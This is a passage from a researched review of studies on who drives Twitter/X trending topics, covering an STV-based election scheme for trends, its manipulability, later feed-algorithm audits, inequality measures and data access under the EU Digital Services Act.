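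STV did this without any data on gender, race or age. To find out why, the team compared how voters ranked the 100 most skewed and the 100 least skewed hashtags for each attribute. Most voters ranked the skewed ones low and the balanced ones high. A hashtag that only one group uses is likely to interest few people outside that group, so it loses to topics with wider appeal when everyone has a vote.

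The demographic labels come from the 2017 study and include all the errors of Face++. If the team added no new labels, at most one in nine of the 15 million users had one. The resulting small samples are unlikely to explain STV's advantage. They should affect plurality voting among active users least, since it picks the hashtags with the most supporters, yet STV's choices were less skewed.

### Would minority concerns lose out?

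By favouring hashtags with a balanced crowd, STV may also keep more of the under-represented groups' own topics off the list, since a hashtag such as #OneAfricaMusicFest counts as skewed because it matters to one group. Women or Black users could then make up a fair share of the people behind each trend while fewer trends were about their particular concerns.

The team's method of inferring interests may add to this. When Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the method with volunteers, some found their top topics too general, with "science" or "technology" where they would have preferred "machine learning" or "big data". The method detected the narrower interests but ranked them lower, because people tend to follow fewer experts on them.

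Proportional representation is meant to protect minorities from being outvoted, and it does so for groups that reach the quota, which here is 9.1%. Black users make up 13.7% of the reference population, so they would win one of the ten places if they all ranked the same hashtags above all others. Black women, at about 7%, fall short of the quota, and middle-aged Black women make up well under 1%. STV therefore guarantees nothing to the group that the 2017 study found most under-represented, even if its members all vote alike.

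One remedy would be to share out places over the whole day. A group with 7% of the users would then be due about 67 of the 960 places that 96 elections fill. Gummadi's slides hint at a similar idea with "fair queueing", a technique that computer networks use to divide capacity over time. *Equality of Voice* treats each election separately and leaves continuous elections to future work.

Silent users also have no say in which hashtags become candidates, because a hashtag qualifies when people who post suddenly use it more.

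### Could someone rig it?

Chakraborty and colleagues argue that STV would be hard to manipulate because working out how to vote insincerely under it is provably NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. They also argue that getting a hashtag onto the list would take about one eleventh of all accounts.

The proof concerns the hardest cases, and typical ones may be easy. Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, simulated millions of single-winner STV elections with up to 128 candidates. In almost all of them, a computer could easily find a way for one voter to change the result or show that there was none. One person could rarely change the result when there were many voters, but in an election with *n* voters, a group of about √*n* casting the same ballot could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time.

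For 15 million users, √*n* is about 3,900, while one eleventh of them is nearly 1.4 million. Walsh's elections were much smaller and often had random votes, so his result doesn't give the number of bots an attacker on Twitter would need. But it shows why the team's estimate is too high. Manipulators who can change the order in which candidates drop out can collect other people's votes, so they don't have to supply the whole quota themselves.

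The software in this scheme infers users' rankings instead of collecting them, which makes it the obvious target for an attacker. Under the rule that Bhattacharya and colleagues used, ten fake Lists could make an account an "expert", and its posts would then affect how the software classified a hashtag for everyone. The platform would also run the inference itself, and users could not check the ballot cast for them against one of their own.

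### After 2019

Chakraborty and Ganguly (2019) summarised the scheme for a wider audience in *Online Social Networks to Foster Long-Term Welfare*, a June article in the magazine *GetMobile*, where they present it as one of several ways to prevent the misuse of social networks. They write that it gives "maximum user satisfaction" and reduces demographic bias, but they don't mention that simple plurality voting among all users also satisfied more than 70% of them. The article also describes tools that the researchers had released to the public, including browser extensions against clickbait and the website showing who made each trend. Neither the article nor the later work discussed here mentions a platform that had adopted the election scheme.

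Patro and three other researchers in Kharagpur, who thank Ganguly for his support, then studied whether fair elections produce politically balanced lists. In *Two-Sided Fairness in Non-Personalised Recommendations* (Mondal, Bal and colleagues, 2020), they applied six voting rules to 865 articles from a Norwegian news site also used in *Equality of Voice*. They scored each list's political balance from −1 (left) to 1 (right), with 0 meaning that the balance matched the time readers spent on each side.

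| Voting rule | User satisfaction | Political bias |
|---|---|---|
| STV | 0.894 | −0.117 |
| Chamberlin–Courant | 0.883 | −0.169 |
| Plurality (one vote each) | 0.878 | −0.115 |
| Bloc voting | 0.856 | −0.240 |
| Monroe | 0.825 | −0.103 |
| k-Borda | 0.800 | 0.033 |

STV satisfied users best, but the list it produced leaned left. k-Borda, which gives points for each position in a ranking, produced the most balanced list but satisfied users least. Mondal and colleagues concluded that platforms need a method that handles both satisfaction and balance, though they did not build one. Their measure of bias is crude, because it counts words that are supposed to mark an article as left-wing or right-wing, and the left-wing words include the Norwegian for "problem", "meeting" and "again".

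A satisfaction score of 0.894 in this study means that, on average, about nine of the ten winning articles were among a user's own ten favourites. More than 63,000 readers must therefore have had nearly the same favourites out of 865 articles. Real readers are unlikely to be so alike. Most of their preference scores were predictions for articles they had never opened, and the software probably predicted much the same for everyone, leaving few differences for proportional representation to reflect.

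More recent work on online discussions avoids the problem by using people's actual choices. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) considers how a platform could use what each user has liked or upvoted to highlight a few comments that represent different groups of users. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) uses the same framework and describes a "coverage" rule, which scores an opinion by how many users approve of it, counting only users the selection does not yet cover. Neither approach needs complete rankings, but users who never react to anything have no vote.

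## The study's influence on audits of social media algorithms

In *Equality of Voice*, Chakraborty and colleagues built on their own team's work, citing the 2017 study as evidence that crowdsourced recommendations can be biased. They suggested that one of the main causes is a lack of fair representation in the crowds behind these recommendations, which their election scheme was meant to fix. Outside the team, Jung and colleagues cited the study in 2018 for a narrower reason, as one of those that had relied on Face++.

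A later audit's resemblance to the 2017 study is weaker evidence of influence. Chakraborty and colleagues urged researchers to examine an algorithm's inputs as well as its outputs, but they likened this to what Kulshrestha and colleagues had done for search. Researchers who later audited inputs could have taken the idea from either paper, or from neither.

Two later papers on closely related subjects do not cite the 2017 study. Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, examined how likes and retweets differed by gender, race and age. (Avijit Ghosh is not the Saptarshi Ghosh of the 2017 team.) Pournaki and Olbrich (2026), in *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, analysed what people write about trending topics in Germany. These and other recent audits address questions that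 the 2017 study left open.

### Measuring inequality without demographic labels

The 2017 team had to infer each user's gender, race and age before it could measure anything. Tomo Lazovich, Kristian Lum and others at Twitter avoided that step by borrowing measures from economics. As Ghosh and colleagues explain, these need only one number for each author, such as how many likes and retweets the author received. One measure is the share of the total that goes to the top 1% of authors. Another is the Gini coefficient. For *N* authors, where author *i* receives *xᵢ* likes and retweets, it is

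Gini = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| / (2*N* Σ*ᵢ* *xᵢ*).

The measure is 0 when everyone receives the same amount and approaches 1 when one author receives everything. A platform can calculate it for each version of a feed that it tests and reject versions that raise it. LinkedIn has used this approach.

The Gini coefficient doesn't depend on who receives the most likes, though. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with six people in two groups, and the following numbers reproduce their results. Suppose the members of one group receive 10, 20 and 30 likes and those of the other receive 40, 50 and 50. The Gini coefficient is 0.25, and the groups average 20 and 46.7 likes. If the person with 10 likes swaps totals with someone who has 50, both groups average 33.3, but the Gini coefficient is still 0.25. Conversely, if likes move only between members of the same group, the Gini coefficient can fall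 to 0.21 while the gap between the groups stays the same.

To test whether the two kinds of inequality move together on a real platform, Ghosh and colleagues started from 1.6 million Twitter accounts that earlier researchers had matched to US voter records. They kept the 174,600 accounts that had tweeted in every month of 2021, which had 269 million tweets between them. Although the abstract uses the term "impression inequality", the team counted likes and retweets rather than views because view counts for these accounts were not public.

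For each day of the year, they calculated the two inequality measures and the average distance between each group's mean and the overall mean of the groups. They then checked whether days with high inequality also had large group gaps, using a rank correlation in which 1 means both measures rank the days in the same order. The correlation reached 0.61 for single attributes and 0.78 for pairs of attributes, such as race and political affiliation. It was weaker when they compared only the best-off group with the worst-off, and for political affiliation alone it was not significant.

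Some of this correlation may be simple arithmetic. One viral tweet raises the top 1%'s share for the day and also raises the average of its author's group, which will often widen the gap between groups. Small groups' averages are easier to move, which could explain why the correlation was stronger for pairs of attributes. Ghosh and colleagues suggest instead that the measures may detect inequality between groups that fairness researchers seldom examine. They also acknowledge that a correlation can't show whether reducing overall inequality would reduce the group gaps, and testing that would take an experiment.

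Ghosh and colleagues' demographic data are better than the 2017 study's in some ways. The voter records have a category for Hispanic users, which Face++ lacked, and they don't require guessing a person's race from a profile picture. But Asian users are heavily under-represented in the data, and voter records leave out most of the teenagers who made up a large part of the 2017 reference population. Ghosh and colleagues measured how people responded to an author's tweets, while the 2017 team measured only who had posted.

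### One user, two feeds

X lets users choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". Researchers can compare the two to estimate what a person would have seen without the algorithm. The 2017 study lacked a similar baseline because it looked only at hashtags that had trended.

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues used data that other researchers had collected from the chronological and algorithmic Twitter feeds of 806 American users in February 2023. Since most of the participants leaned left, the team matched 188 right-leaning users with 188 similar left-leaning ones. These 376 people each saw posts from about 85 accounts in the chronological feed but only 47 in the algorithmic one. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 participants and the algorithmic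 feeds of 179. Six major news organisations, including the *New York Times* and Fox News, were among the ten accounts that reached the most people in the chronological feed, but none of the six were in the top ten for the algorithmic feed.

Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from the algorithm than left-leaning ones. But the difference disappeared once the team accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified and whether Musk had replied to it or shared its posts. This changes the likely explanation for the gap, but people still saw more from right-leaning accounts. Similarly, Black women would still be underrepresented among promoters in the 2017 results even if their posting habits explained why.

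For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed, for a total of about 268,500 posts per feed.

| Type of post | Chronological feed (%) | Algorithmic feed (%) |
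|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7 | 11.3 |
| From political activists | 21.5 | 27.3 |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4 | 51.6 |
| Conservative content | 14.6 | 17.1 |
| Liberal content | 32.0 | 33.0 |

Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because users kept following the conservative activists they had begun to follow while the algorithm was on. The experiment supports Chakraborty and colleagues' assumption that a platform's choice of what to display matters to its users, though only for feeds and not for the trending list.

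An earlier audit seems to conflict with this one, but the two results are probably compatible. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, tracked 243 users for three weeks in late 2023, restricting each to one feed for a week and then to the other. They also found less news in the algorithmic feed, but its news sources were less extreme and slightly more reliable. They rated news sources, so a feed could do well on their measure while also containing more posts from activists.

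Comparing feeds does not completely isolate the ranking algorithm. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes a newer design in which automated accounts split their time evenly between the two feeds. According to the paper, "For you" also draws on accounts the user doesn't follow, so the feeds differ in both which posts are available and how X ranks them. Activity in one feed can also affect what the other displays.

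Reading the code directly could avoid these problems, but X has published much, but not all, of it. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the "For you" feed back through a release of roughly 615,000 lines and found 13 places where the running system depends on something X left out, including the actual values of the 30 weights that determine a post's score.

Auditors can misjudge an algorithm's effects even when they can read its code. The code that Twitter released in 2023 multiplied the scores of paying "Blue" subscribers by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Yet Efstratiou and colleagues found that in February of that year, these subscribers were no more visible than unverified accounts. Twitter may have added the multipliers after February, or other parts of the system may have cancelled them out.

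All of these feed audits focus on politics, news or how the feed works. They do not show whether X's algorithm makes Black women, or any other group in the 2017 study, more or less visible than a chronological feed would.

### Newer evidence on trends

Pournaki and Olbrich studied the trending list itself. They retrieved Germany's trends every 15 minutes from March 2021 to July 2023 and kept the five that appeared most often each day. They then searched for German-language tweets containing those terms on the same day and the next. They collected 19.1 million tweets about 2,693 trends and analysed 17.7 million of the tweets.

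They used a language model to sort the tweets into three types. "Antagonising" tweets portray an opponent as an enemy or insult them, "critical" tweets object to what someone has said or done, and the rest do neither. About 33% of tweets were antagonising and 21% were critical. The two authors had labelled 1,000 tweets by hand and initially disagreed on about a quarter of them, so the distinctions between the types are not clear-cut. They used the hand labels to correct the overall percentages for the model's mistakes.

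In the four months for which Pournaki and Olbrich also had a random 1% sample, 32.5% of the tweets about trends were antagonising, compared with 18.2% of German-language tweets in general. This difference doesn't show that Twitter's algorithm favoured hostile topics because, as they point out, trends are often about political disputes, while the random sample contains a lot of everyday conversation. Separating the two explanations would require comparing trends with equally political topics that didn't make the list.

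Pournaki and Olbrich also examined the political leanings of users who took part in trends, grouping them into left-leaning and right-leaning camps by whom they retweeted. In the right-leaning camp, 48.8% of tweets were antagonising, compared with 28.4% in the left-leaning one. The thousand most active retweeters did much to spread such tweets. They shared antagonising tweets by their own side's most popular accounts about twice as often as tweets that were neither antagonising nor critical.

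But these users did not necessarily make the topics trend. The collection combines tweets from before and after a topic reached the list, so it mixes promoters with adopters, in the 2017 study's terms. It may also miss the earliest tweets.

Some of the accounts behind a trend may belong to spammers or coordinated groups. Chakraborty and colleagues mention earlier research on how spammers exploit trending topics, but they describe no step to remove automated or coordinated accounts from their data. Spammers who join a topic once it is trending would count as adopters. A group that uses many accounts to push a topic onto the list would count as many promoters if each account had a picture of one face. Face++ would label the faces in those pictures, regardless of who ran the accounts. A few such campaigns would have little effect on the reference population of 1.7 million, but they could easily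 distort the demographics of a crowd of 100 promoters.

### Could the study be repeated?

Chakraborty and colleagues built a public website, Who-Makes-Trends, that for a while let anyone repeat a small part of the study by looking up the gender, race and age of the people who had promoted a trend in the United States. They hoped it would help social media users, journalists, researchers and developers of recommendation systems. They also suggested it to government agencies that wanted to understand public opinion "during moments of unrest".

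Although the site described crowds, it inferred the race of individual people who had not agreed to this, a practice that Ghosh and colleagues flag as an ethical problem. The site no longer works. In a notice on its front page, the team blames changes to Twitter's data interface since 2023, including limits on free data collection.

X still has a trending list. According to Pournaki and Olbrich, who cite a 2025 help page, it tailors trends to each account's activity by default, and users can turn this off by choosing a location. A new study could therefore collect the same kind of untailored list as the 2017 team. The other requirements are harder to meet:

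| What a repeat would need | What the 2017 team had | Possible source today |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from before each topic trended | A free 1% sample of tweets | A continuous sample, paid for or obtained under EU law |
| Hashtags that never trended | Collected but not analysed | The same sample |
| View counts | None | X's internal records |
| Gender, race and age | Face++ labels | Voter records or a survey |

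The sample has to be continuous because nobody knows in advance which topics will trend. A researcher who starts collecting tweets once a hashtag is trending may miss the people who made it trend.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers one way to get the data. It places extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. As Bekavac and Mayer explain, approved researchers can request non-public data from these platforms if they need it to study "systemic risks", which include harm to fundamental rights and public debate. The platforms must also give researchers access to public data.

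On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaching the second duty and for two other breaches, which concerned its paid checkmarks and its database of advertisements. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes this as the first non-compliance decision under the act. The Commission found that researchers could no longer collect data independently and that X's application process for data access was full of obstacles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

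In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the problems and gave the company six months, until about mid-January 2027. An independent auditor will check the measures, according to The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). The Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, had judged the plan inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X's action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). The US government has announced that it will support the ongoing effort to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

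Even if X complies, these rules are poorly suited to research like the original study. They cover research into risks in the EU, so a request for data on American trends would be hard to justify. A study of trends in Germany or France would fit better, but EU privacy law treats racial origin as one of the most protected kinds of personal data, so a researcher there could not simply run millions of profile pictures through a face classifier.

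The United States has the opposite problem: its voter records offer good demographic data, but the EU's access rules do not oblige X to supply a complete collection of tweets for a study of American trends. With such a collection, the group that Ghosh and colleagues studied would be large enough. Its members posted about 1,540 tweets each in 2021, of which a 1% sample would have caught about 15. A complete collection from 174,600 such users would contain as many tweets as a 1% sample from 17 million similar users.

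Researchers could instead ask people for their gender, race, age and account names. Gauthier and colleagues did something similar, using demographic data from the survey company YouGov and 2,387 participants who let them see which accounts they followed. This approach would avoid the face classifier and the voter records, but a group of that size is far too small to study trends. Even if one user in a thousand posted on a topic before it trended, the group would contain only two or three of these promoters.
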